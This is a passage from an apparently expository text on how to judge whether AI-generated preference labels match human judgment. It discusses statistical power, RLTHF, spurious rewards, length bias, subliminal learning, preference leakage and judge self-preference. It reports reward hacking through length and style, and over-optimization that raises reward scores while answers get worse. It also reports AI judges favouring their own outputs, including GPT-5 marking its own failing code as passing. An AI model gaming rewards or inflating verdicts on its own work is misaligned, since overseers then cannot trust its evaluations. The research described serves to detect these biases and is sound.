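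Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 sets of answers across all their human evaluations, with three raters per set. Three ratings of the same set provide less information than ratings of three different sets would. Their p-value of 0.07 for the three-point gap is consistent with about 1,500 independent comparisons per student. A study of that size would miss a real three-point difference more than half the time.

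Comparing the two students directly takes fewer comparisons than testing each against the baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a student that beats the baseline 71% of the time should beat one that manages 68% in about 53.5% of direct comparisons. Detecting that difference takes about 1,600 comparisons in total, instead of 7,400. Lee and colleagues directly compared students trained on human and AI labels. On summaries, the student trained on AI labels won 50% of comparisons, or 47% after the length correction.

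Students with equal win rates can have different faults. Researchers who read the summaries found that the student trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as an age that was not in the post, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A follow-up on 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a test that small would reliably detect only a preference of about two to one or stronger.

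Showing that two students are about equally good requires an equivalence test. Before the evaluation, the researcher sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say three points. After the evaluation, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the students equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. Setting the margin in advance is important because a researcher who has seen the results can always choose one wide enough.

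For example, win rates of 73% and 71%, each from 1,500 comparisons, give an interval of about −0.7 to 4.7 points for the difference. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also extends beyond three points, so the students haven't passed the equivalence test. The result is therefore inconclusive. If the students were equal, they would need about 3,900 comparisons each to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

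Even if a student model passes an equivalence test, that is weak evidence that the labels match human judgment. Lee and colleagues' two labellers were 15 points apart in agreement but only three points apart in win rate, so a test with a margin of three or four points on win rate could easily find them equivalent. A developer who wants to claim equal agreement should set the margin on agreement itself. If an AI labeller and a second person both match the original annotator about 75% of the time, showing that their rates are within five points takes about 1,300 pairs for each, or fewer if both label the same pairs.

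### Students that beat the human-label baseline

Sometimes a model trained on AI-generated labels outperforms one trained on human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, combined AI labels with a small number of human ones. They first had GPT-4o label every pair, then trained a reward model on those labels. Next, they looked for pairs where the reward model gave GPT-4o's choice a low score relative to the alternative. Such a label doesn't fit the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices, so it is more likely to be a mistake.

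They replaced some of these suspect labels with human ones, then trained a new reward model on the AI labels that looked safe and several copies of each human label. After several rounds, the final reward model relabelled the whole dataset. The method used human labels for only 6% of pairs in a chat dataset and 7% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. These labels came from the existing datasets, not from new annotation.

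The students were 3-billion-parameter models trained with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with the SFT model's on about 4,000 test prompts.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, chat | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on suspect pairs (RLTHF) | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human, revised by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
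| Human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF's students beat those trained on a full set of human labels. If RLTHF's labels had matched the human ones exactly, the students would have tied, apart from chance. Chance could explain the leads over students trained on the revised labels, which are only 2.4 and 2.1 points. With 4,000 separate comparisons for each student, gaps this large would appear about 3% and 5% of the time if the students were equal. If the leads are real, some of the labels that differed from the human ones led to answers that Claude preferred. Either those labels were better than the human ones, or Claude's preferences differ from people's.

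Xu and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that human labels contain noise and bias and that their method trains the reward model on cleaner data. Their explanation is plausible. The students trained on GPT-4o's labels alone did worst on both datasets, which counts against the idea that Claude scores answers higher just for matching another model's preferences. The researchers also chose a judge from a different company and told it to favour concise answers.

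Judges are still biased, though. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models. Judges preferred their own output more strongly than in the original study. They also still preferred longer answers, but less strongly than before.

Xu and colleagues changed some of the labels in their "human" baseline. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed every label it disagreed with (25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels), and treated the result as the correct answers throughout the study. The revised chat labels therefore matched the annotators' choices only 75% of the time, yet the student trained on them had a win rate 4.7 points higher than the student trained on the original labels.

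The researchers take this as a sign that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But they are inferring the quality of the labels from a student's score, and no person checked the reversed labels. The procedure removes whatever doesn't fit the majority pattern, which could include minority tastes as well as mistakes. More consistent labels may also simply be easier to learn from.

A researcher could test whether RLTHF's lead comes from its labels or from the evaluator by asking several new people to judge the pairs on which RLTHF's labels differ from the human ones, without showing them either label. A reward model trained on RLTHF's final chat labels matched the revised human labels on 91.8% of test pairs, so the two sets of labels differ on perhaps one pair in twelve, which is enough to draw a sample of 300. If the new judges mostly agree with RLTHF's labels, those labels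 are better. If they mostly agree with the human labels but Claude agrees with RLTHF's, the evaluator is biased. An even split would suggest that the gain came from something else, such as consistency.

People should also compare the two students' answers directly, without knowing which student wrote which. If RLTHF's lead disappears in that comparison, the model judge probably caused it. Lee and colleagues' harmless dialogue experiment already used human raters, so a biased model judge can't explain why AI labels did better there.

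### Low agreement on open-ended judgments

Summaries and chat answers are fairly easy to judge. Proposals for AI safety research are harder, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with people about their quality. The paper used agreement with experienced researchers as the measure because progress on many safety questions has no objective test.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

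At first, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, close to chance. Even after discussion, agreement was clearly above chance (68%) only when a researcher reported strong confidence. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised it to about 80%. Discussion and the choice of pairs therefore raised human agreement by more than 25 points.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs. Other researchers matched its labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. The human ceiling can't explain this gap. If the researchers who supplied the labels were as accurate as those who checked them, both would be right about 87% of the time by the earlier formula. A model with 60% agreement would then be right about 64% of the time. If the labels were more accurate than that, the model's accuracy would be closer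 to 60%.

Even the top score, Fable 5's 60%, may be inflated by chance. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about five points, which is also the spread that random guessing would produce on 92 pairs. The best of 19 random guessers would be expected to score about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but this implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. On those 18 pairs, the models seem to have favoured the proposal that answered the question more directly, although their instructions included a rubric telling the researchers not to focus on this.

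Newer models didn't do reliably better. Successive versions of Claude Opus from November 2025 to July 2026 scored 54%, 45%, 49%, 55% and 51%. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each scored 48%. With only 92 pairs, the test could easily miss a modest improvement, but not a rise to the human rate of 77%. Models can therefore become much more capable in general without visibly improving their agreement on this kind of judgment.

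The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not. A co-author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked it over. The labels also represent a narrow range of opinion, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and four supplied none.

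A model's judgment may be useful even if its agreement with experts is low. Baig and colleagues mention other studies that measure research judgment by citations, publication or the results of experiments instead of experts' preferences. A student model trained on another model's labels might score high on one of those measures even if the labels matched researchers' preferences no better than chance.

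## Gains that do not come from the labels' judgment

A student model can improve after training on a labeller's preferences even if the preferences contributed very little. The training data may contain better text than the student had seen before, or training may bring out an ability the student already had.

### Stronger text in the training data

In many public RLAIF pipelines from 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote the example responses for the SFT stage, and GPT-4, a much stronger model, then gave the feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from using a stronger model.

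They took instructions from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and trained each base model in three ways:

- imitation of GPT-3.5's responses to all the instructions
- imitation of GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the instructions, then DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%
- imitation of GPT-4's responses to all the instructions

Each preference pair contained one response from GPT-3.5 and one from the student. To evaluate the students, GPT-4 compared their answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test, with those of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 therefore both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, which should have favoured the students trained on its preferences.

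For every base model, AI feedback beat imitation of GPT-3.5, often by more than ten points of win rate, but imitation of GPT-4 did as well as AI feedback or better. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and gave the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing to imitation alone.

Training on GPT-4's preferences did improve on imitation of GPT-3.5, but a simple rule of always preferring GPT-3.5's response might have worked as well. GPT-3.5 wrote better responses than most of the students, so this rule would presumably have picked the better response most of the time. Sharma and colleagues didn't train a student on such labels, so we can't tell how much GPT-4's judgment added.

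The choice of student model affected the win rate far more than which model's responses were in the training pairs. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs with its own responses and 68.5% after training on pairs with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's.

Sharma and colleagues also simulated a task with 100 possible responses, ranked by true quality. A teacher's responses centred on the 80th percentile and a student's on the 40th. One copy of the student imitated the teacher. Another learned from 500,000 pairs of the student's own responses, labelled by true quality, but did worse than the first copy because it had too few good responses to learn from.

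The researchers still expect AI feedback to beat imitation if some of the student's own responses are better than the teacher's and the labels are good. They warn against applying the result to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones. The models are from early 2024 or before, so the size of the effect may well be different now.

A developer can control for stronger text by training another student to imitate the best responses that enter the pipeline. Only an improvement over that student is evidence about the labels.

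### The gap between the paired responses

Preference training can work even when both responses are weak, provided one is better than the other. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this idea by pairing responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and treating the larger model's response as the better one. On a set of 11 benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model built from the same base with help from much stronger models such as GPT-4o.

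A student can learn from models weaker than itself. Suppose the 3-billion-parameter model makes arithmetic errors in 20% of its responses, the smaller model in 35%, and the student in 10%. Imitating the 3-billion-parameter model would make the student worse. But errors are more common in the rejected responses than in the chosen ones, so preference training pushes the student away from making errors, which can lower its error rate below 10%.

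A rule can label the pairs without reading the responses by always choosing the larger model's response. If people would prefer that response in 70% of pairs, the rule's labels agree with them 70% of the time. A careful judge might reach 85%. But if most of the training gain comes from the gap between the two models, students trained on the two sets of labels could score about the same, and the careful judge would get credit for a gain that the rule could have produced.

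Judgment can matter more when the better response is less obvious. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes earlier work by Yao and colleagues, who took pairs of wrong answers and trained a model to prefer the one closer to the truth. This improved the model's performance, and labels from a GPT-4 judge worked better than the alternatives they tried.

A developer can control for differences in strength between models by drawing both responses from the same model, so that the labeller can't do well by recognizing the stronger writer. If the dataset already mixes models, the developer can train a comparison student on labels that always favour the stronger model's response.

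### Length and style

Raters and judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a student can raise its win rate by writing more. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models trained on three public preference datasets and found that much of the increase in reward during training came from longer responses. When the reward model was replaced with a reward based only on length, which doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or useful, training still reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model.

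The evaluator can strongly favor longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, compared a version of GPT-4 with itself. It won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for more detail. Their correction uses a regression, as Lee and colleagues' does, but also accounts for the two models and the difficulty of the instruction. The correction narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and a ranking based on users' votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

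Sharma and colleagues reported win rates without this correction, so length may account for part of their ten-point gains, as it may have in Lee and colleagues' study. Queen and Zou's retests suggest that judges still favor longer responses, though less than they used to.

A length correction can also remove too much. Some answers are longer because they contain something useful, and a labeller that prefers them for that reason is showing good judgment. I would therefore be wary of treating the corrected win rate as the true one, and would read the corrected and uncorrected rates as a range.

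Length is also only one feature of style. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a student trained against a model that scores individual steps of reasoning. When the researchers rephrased the student's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared. Rephrasing is a useful control because it changes the wording but not the content. A developer can also train a comparison student on labels that always favour the longer response, and check whether the real labels produce better results.

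### Abilities the student already had

Training can improve a student even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with a common reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. For each question, the student writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Normally a program gives the reward by checking the final answer. Shao and colleagues replaced this check with worse and worse substitutes, then tested the students on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

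| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The student's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Someone who saw only a gain of 20 points could not tell whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The useful figure is the 7.7-point difference between the gains from correct and random rewards.

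The result depended heavily on the student model and the test. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after every model's training data cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B too. The other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Part of the gain may reflect an unfairly low starting score. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code, and those answers were much more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to over 90%. But starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's accuracy by 15.0 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same researchers, reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt that had nothing to do with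 the task. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reported gains from reinforcement learning look larger than they are because of weak baselines like this one. Giving the untrained model the best available prompt before comparing it with the trained model would control for this.

Scores can also rise because a student attempts more questions, since a test that counts only correct answers rewards extra guessing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model with a reasoning model of the same family and size on factual questions. The ordinary model left 1,136 questions unanswered, and the reasoning model left 103. On the questions both attempted, the reasoning model was less accurate, at 10.0% against 12.5%.

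### The dispute over random rewards

Random rewards should have no effect on average, because they are as likely to lower the probability of a good answer as to raise it. Researchers have proposed several reasons why some students improve anyway.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Common habits therefore have more room to grow than rare ones. If a common habit is useful, as writing code was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rises as the habit becomes more frequent. When they turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and the results varied by chance from run to run.

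*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. In its runs, the same model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. The paper also calculated that the main learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio doesn't rule out the clipping explanation, because with random rewards the main signal averages out to zero, while a small correction in a constant direction adds up. The training runs are stronger evidence against it.

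Chen and colleagues instead emphasize the strength of the model. Suppose c of the G answers in a group are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers a combined advantage of:

c(G − c)/G

Chen and colleagues show that when c of G answers are correct, random rewards reduce this advantage by an average of c(G − c)/G, which they call the damage. With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so it is smaller for strong models. But in both cases the damage equals the whole advantage, so on average nothing is left to learn from. The formula helps to explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

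The effect also appeared outside Qwen. A Llama model that had been further trained on a stronger model's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, before the training became unstable.

A third explanation is that the student models' training data already included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word on 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none and answered 2% correctly. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards reliably improved its performance.

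In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of memorization inside a Qwen model. They traced the retrieval of memorized answers to a few middle layers, which random or incorrect rewards seemed to activate. Contamination probably explains much of the original result. It also complicates Chen and colleagues' Llama experiment, because both the Llama base model and the model it had learned from showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

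Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training on newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of general pretraining, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5. Soon after the model began training on more specialized material, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs in that average ended between 59% and 77.5% accuracy, and the others gained far less. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, exceeding 10 points for only three versions.

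Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With the other set, the average gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The quality of the answers can't explain this difference, so something about the student model must matter. In another test, they replaced the questions with random tokens. Some runs still improved greatly if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but none did without it. Training may simply have made it easier for the model to use abilities it already had.

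The choice of training prompts also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reproduced Qwen's gains with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, the model hardly improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. They argue that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which helps only if the model tends to be right.

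Their own results don't fit this account neatly. OLMo 3 began with 86% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but fell to about 32% after training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. A model that was usually right should have been a good candidate for improvement under both this account and Chen and colleagues'.

As of October 2026, Gupta and Joshi regarded the question as open, noting that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Several of the explanations may be partly right. For judging labels, the existence of the effect matters more than its cause.

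### What carries over to preference labels

These experiments all used mathematics problems and none used preference labels, so the 21.4 points shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the effect of random preference labels. There is some reason to expect that effect to be smaller. If a coin toss decides every preference label, the error rate e is 0.5, and the earlier formula for random errors gives a learned preference of 50% for every pair, so a student trained with DPO on enough of these labels would learn no preference.

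A reward model trained on a limited set of random labels would pick up accidental patterns in them and apply those patterns consistently to every response. The student could learn to satisfy these patterns, and its behaviour could change a lot, for better or worse.

Developers still need a comparison to measure what the labels contributed. They can shuffle the labels and train a second student on the same pairs in the same way. The difference between the two students measures the labels' contribution much better than the improvement over the SFT model does. It still doesn't measure agreement with human judgment, because a student trained on labels that track response length or favor the stronger writer would also beat one trained on shuffled labels.

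Testing several kinds of student is also important. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one of those studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with no reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. A developer who tested only the Qwen model could easily conclude that the rewards were accurate.

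### Traits that pass between related models

A labeller can also pass a trait to a student through text that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a second model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes names cats, and may answer in a playful, cat-loving style.

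In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the two models sharing the same base model. A likely reason is that the numbers contain faint statistical traces of the first model's internal state. A student with nearly the same parameters can reproduce those traces by changing in the same direction, and it acquires the trait in the process. Training on the same numbers doesn't move a student with a different base toward the trait.

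Researchers have found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, but it is unclear how general it is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation on its models.

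Subliminal learning is most relevant when the labeller writes part of the training data, such as example responses or corrections, because the student could pick up the labeller's tastes from that text regardless of the labels. Preference labels alone carry much less information. Each holds at most one bit, so 50,000 of them amount to about six kilobytes, whereas 50,000 written responses could easily fill a hundred megabytes. Traits might still pass through labels, but the experiments with numbers don't show that they do.

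A developer can test for this by training two students on identical data, one built on the labeller's base model and one on a different base. If only the student that shares the labeller's base picks up the labeller's habits, the cause is probably the shared base and not the content of the labels. The two base models will usually differ in ability too, so it is best to measure a specific habit as well as the overall score.

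## When the labeller's preferences also decide the score

Suppose a labeller always prefers the answer with an even number of words. A student trained on its labels learns to write only such answers, while the SFT model does so half the time. If the same labeller then compares the two models, it picks the student on the half of the prompts where the SFT model's answer has an odd number of words and splits the rest evenly. The student's win rate is therefore 75%. People comparing the same answers would have no preference, so they would give the student a win rate of 50%.

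This is circular evaluation, in which a developer trains a student towards a labeller's preferences and then scores it with an evaluator that shares them. The 75% shows that the student learned what the labels taught, but not that people agree with the labels, since the score would be just as high if they didn't. Real labellers match human preferences better than this one does, so their students' scores combine improvements that people would notice with changes that only the labeller prefers, and a single win rate doesn't show how much comes from each.

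### Degrees of circularity

The problem is worse when the evaluator and the labeller share more traits that people don't. This table lists cases roughly from most to least severe.

| Evaluator | What it may share with the labeller |
|---|---|
| The same model with the same prompt | All its preferences, including any that come from the wording of the prompt |
| Another model from the same family | Tastes that come from a common design and overlapping training data |
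| A model from a different family | Tastes that both learned from similar data or from each other's outputs |
| A reward model fitted to the same labels | Whatever patterns it learned from the labels |
| Human raters | Tastes that the labeller picked up from people, such as a liking for long answers |

A reward model trained on an AI labeller's labels imitates that labeller and belongs near the top of the table, while one trained on human labels mostly reproduces its annotators' habits. Scoring the student with the same reward model that trained it is worst, because over-optimization can then raise the score while the answers get worse.

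Choosing a judge from another company helps, but it is hard to know how much. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). How to measure this relatedness is still an open question.

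### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured what happens when the model that produced a student's training data is related to the judge. They distinguish three kinds of relatedness:

- The same model fills both roles.
- One model inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from that model or trained it on that model's outputs.
- The two belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

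In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B to imitate each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They used versions without any post-training so that these student models would not already have learned from another model. They then compared the students two at a time, with the two students' teachers as judges, on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and the 500 harder prompts of Arena-Hard.

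On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. When Gemini judged the same two students, it preferred GPT-4o's in only 36.8%. Each judge put its own student first. To summarize such results, the researchers calculate a leakage score:

leakage score = ½ × [ (a − m)/m + (b − n)/n ]

Here a is the first student's win rate under its own teacher, m is the average of its win rates under the two judges, and b and n are the same figures for the second student. In the example, a is 55.1, m is 45.95, b is 63.2 and n is 54.05, so the score is 18.4%. This is close to the 18.3-point gap between the judges, as it always will be when the students have nearly equal average win rates and there are no ties. If the true win rate is midway between the two judges' figures, each judge inflated its own student's win rate by about nine points.

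| Teachers, also acting as judges | Leakage score, Mistral students | Leakage score, Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama don't necessarily mean that the two judges are unbiased. The leakage score compares two judges with each other, so it detects only preferences they don't share. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrated the same kind of answer, they would overrate the same students, and the score would still be zero. The two may also be less biased than Gemini. When three annotators compared answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions, Gemini showed the strongest bias towards its own students relative to the human majority, and Llama the weakest.

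The researchers varied the relatedness using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

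For the inheritance rows, a student taught by the judge wrote the training data for a second student. The judge's preferences carried through this extra step almost unchanged. Using a different model from the same family reduced the leakage by more than half, so GPT-4 Turbo is a better judge than GPT-4o for a student of GPT-4o, though it is still not independent.

In all these experiments, the students imitated text written by the judge or a related model. Li and colleagues also tested preference labels. Students first trained on human-written examples produced two responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o or Gemini marked the better one. After DPO on these labels, the leakage score was only 5.2%.

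The 5.2% figure is reassuringly low, and it fits with how little information preference labels carry. Under the same midway assumption, though, it still means that each judge inflated its student's win rate by about two and a half points. Lee and colleagues' two labellers produced students only three points apart, so leakage of this size could easily determine which of two labellers looks better. The true inflation could also be larger, because the score doesn't capture any preferences that GPT-4o and Gemini share with each other but not with people.

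Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The judges were bad at recognizing their own students' answers, with 41% to 53% accuracy when they saw one answer at a time. But a small classifier trained for this could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the teachers had detectably influenced the text. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. Mathematics questions showed the least leakage, presumably because a judge's taste matters less when an answer is either right or wrong.

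Mixing in other data reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. The score rose with the share of training data that came from the judge, and there was no clear threshold below which the leakage disappeared. Warning the judge against favouritism didn't help. On comparisons with human labels, the excess of errors in favour of models related to GPT-4 was 17.8 points without a warning and 18.3 with one. A statistical correction based on held-out examples reduced the excess to 7.3 points.

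### Does a judge prefer its own answers?

A judge may also favour its own text. This bias affects the labels when the pairs include the labeller's own responses, and it can affect the student's score if the student has learned to write like the labeller.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and judge the summaries. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries considerably more strongly than the annotators did, so quality alone didn't seem to explain its preference. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition.

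A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this problem with earlier measurements, which compare a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers. It instead compares the judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments" that stand in for their real quality.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the need for a stand-in by using questions with checkable answers and looking at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On competition mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it in 86% of cases. Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. A judge like this would give fairly accurate averages but usually fail on the items where its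 own answer is wrong.

Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem will also struggle to recognize a correct solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for both equally often, its preference doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

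Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. When the researchers reran the news summary experiment with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own worse summaries less than other models' worse ones. Some self-preference remained elsewhere. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points more than other models' wrong answers, although this result comes from only 50 questions.

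The remedy depends on the cause. If a judge favours its own text, a judge from another company should help. If the judge can't tell which answer is right, a different judge of similar ability will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the developer needs a better judge or an answer key.

Newer models still have this problem. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on criteria that a program could check. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly marked the test as passed 20 times as often for its own code as for code from unrelated models.

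The 20-to-1 ratio sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall and mistakes were rare. GPT-5's failures may also be subtler than those of weaker models. Comparing only code of similar difficulty reduced the ratio to between 7 and 15, which is still large. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was only 1.8 before that adjustment, and several other judges showed no clear bias. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant effect.

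On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more points out of 100 than its general leniency would predict, but it marked down GPT-OSS 120B, another OpenAI model, by 1.5 points. The reference was a majority vote of five other models, so these figures measure departures from the other models' judgments, not from doctors'. In the tests with checkable instructions, a panel of judges was less biased than its individual members but still biased.

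*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the work and the severity of each judge. Displayed labels did change the scores. Judges gave their own work an average of 5.16 when it was labelled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labelled as another model's. Hiding the author's name is therefore an easy precaution.

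These studies suggest that self-preference is real but varies widely between judges and tasks, and that the early measurements probably exaggerated it. A developer can't assume that a particular labeller does or doesn't have the bias. Leakage through style is probably a bigger problem for inferring human agreement from training results, because a student can pick up a judge's style even when the judge wrote none of the answers being compared.

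### Evaluators in the published studies

Several experiments on AI feedback contain a circular step that biases their results in a particular direction. This doesn't necessarily invalidate them, since a result that goes against the bias can be more convincing because of it.

| Study | Who or what scored the students | Connection with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-4 or Claude | The same model, with the same prompt template, had labelled the training pairs |
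| Metcalf and colleagues | The task's built-in reward | It had produced the program's labels |
| Plesner and colleagues | Three frontier models | The same three had measured the labellers' agreement |
| Tao and Li | A separate reward model and GPT-4 | Neither was the small labeller under test |
| Lee and colleagues | Human raters | A model judge had helped choose which version of each student they saw |

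Sharma and colleagues chose this arrangement to give AI feedback its best chance, so they find it surprising that plain imitation of GPT-4 still did as well.

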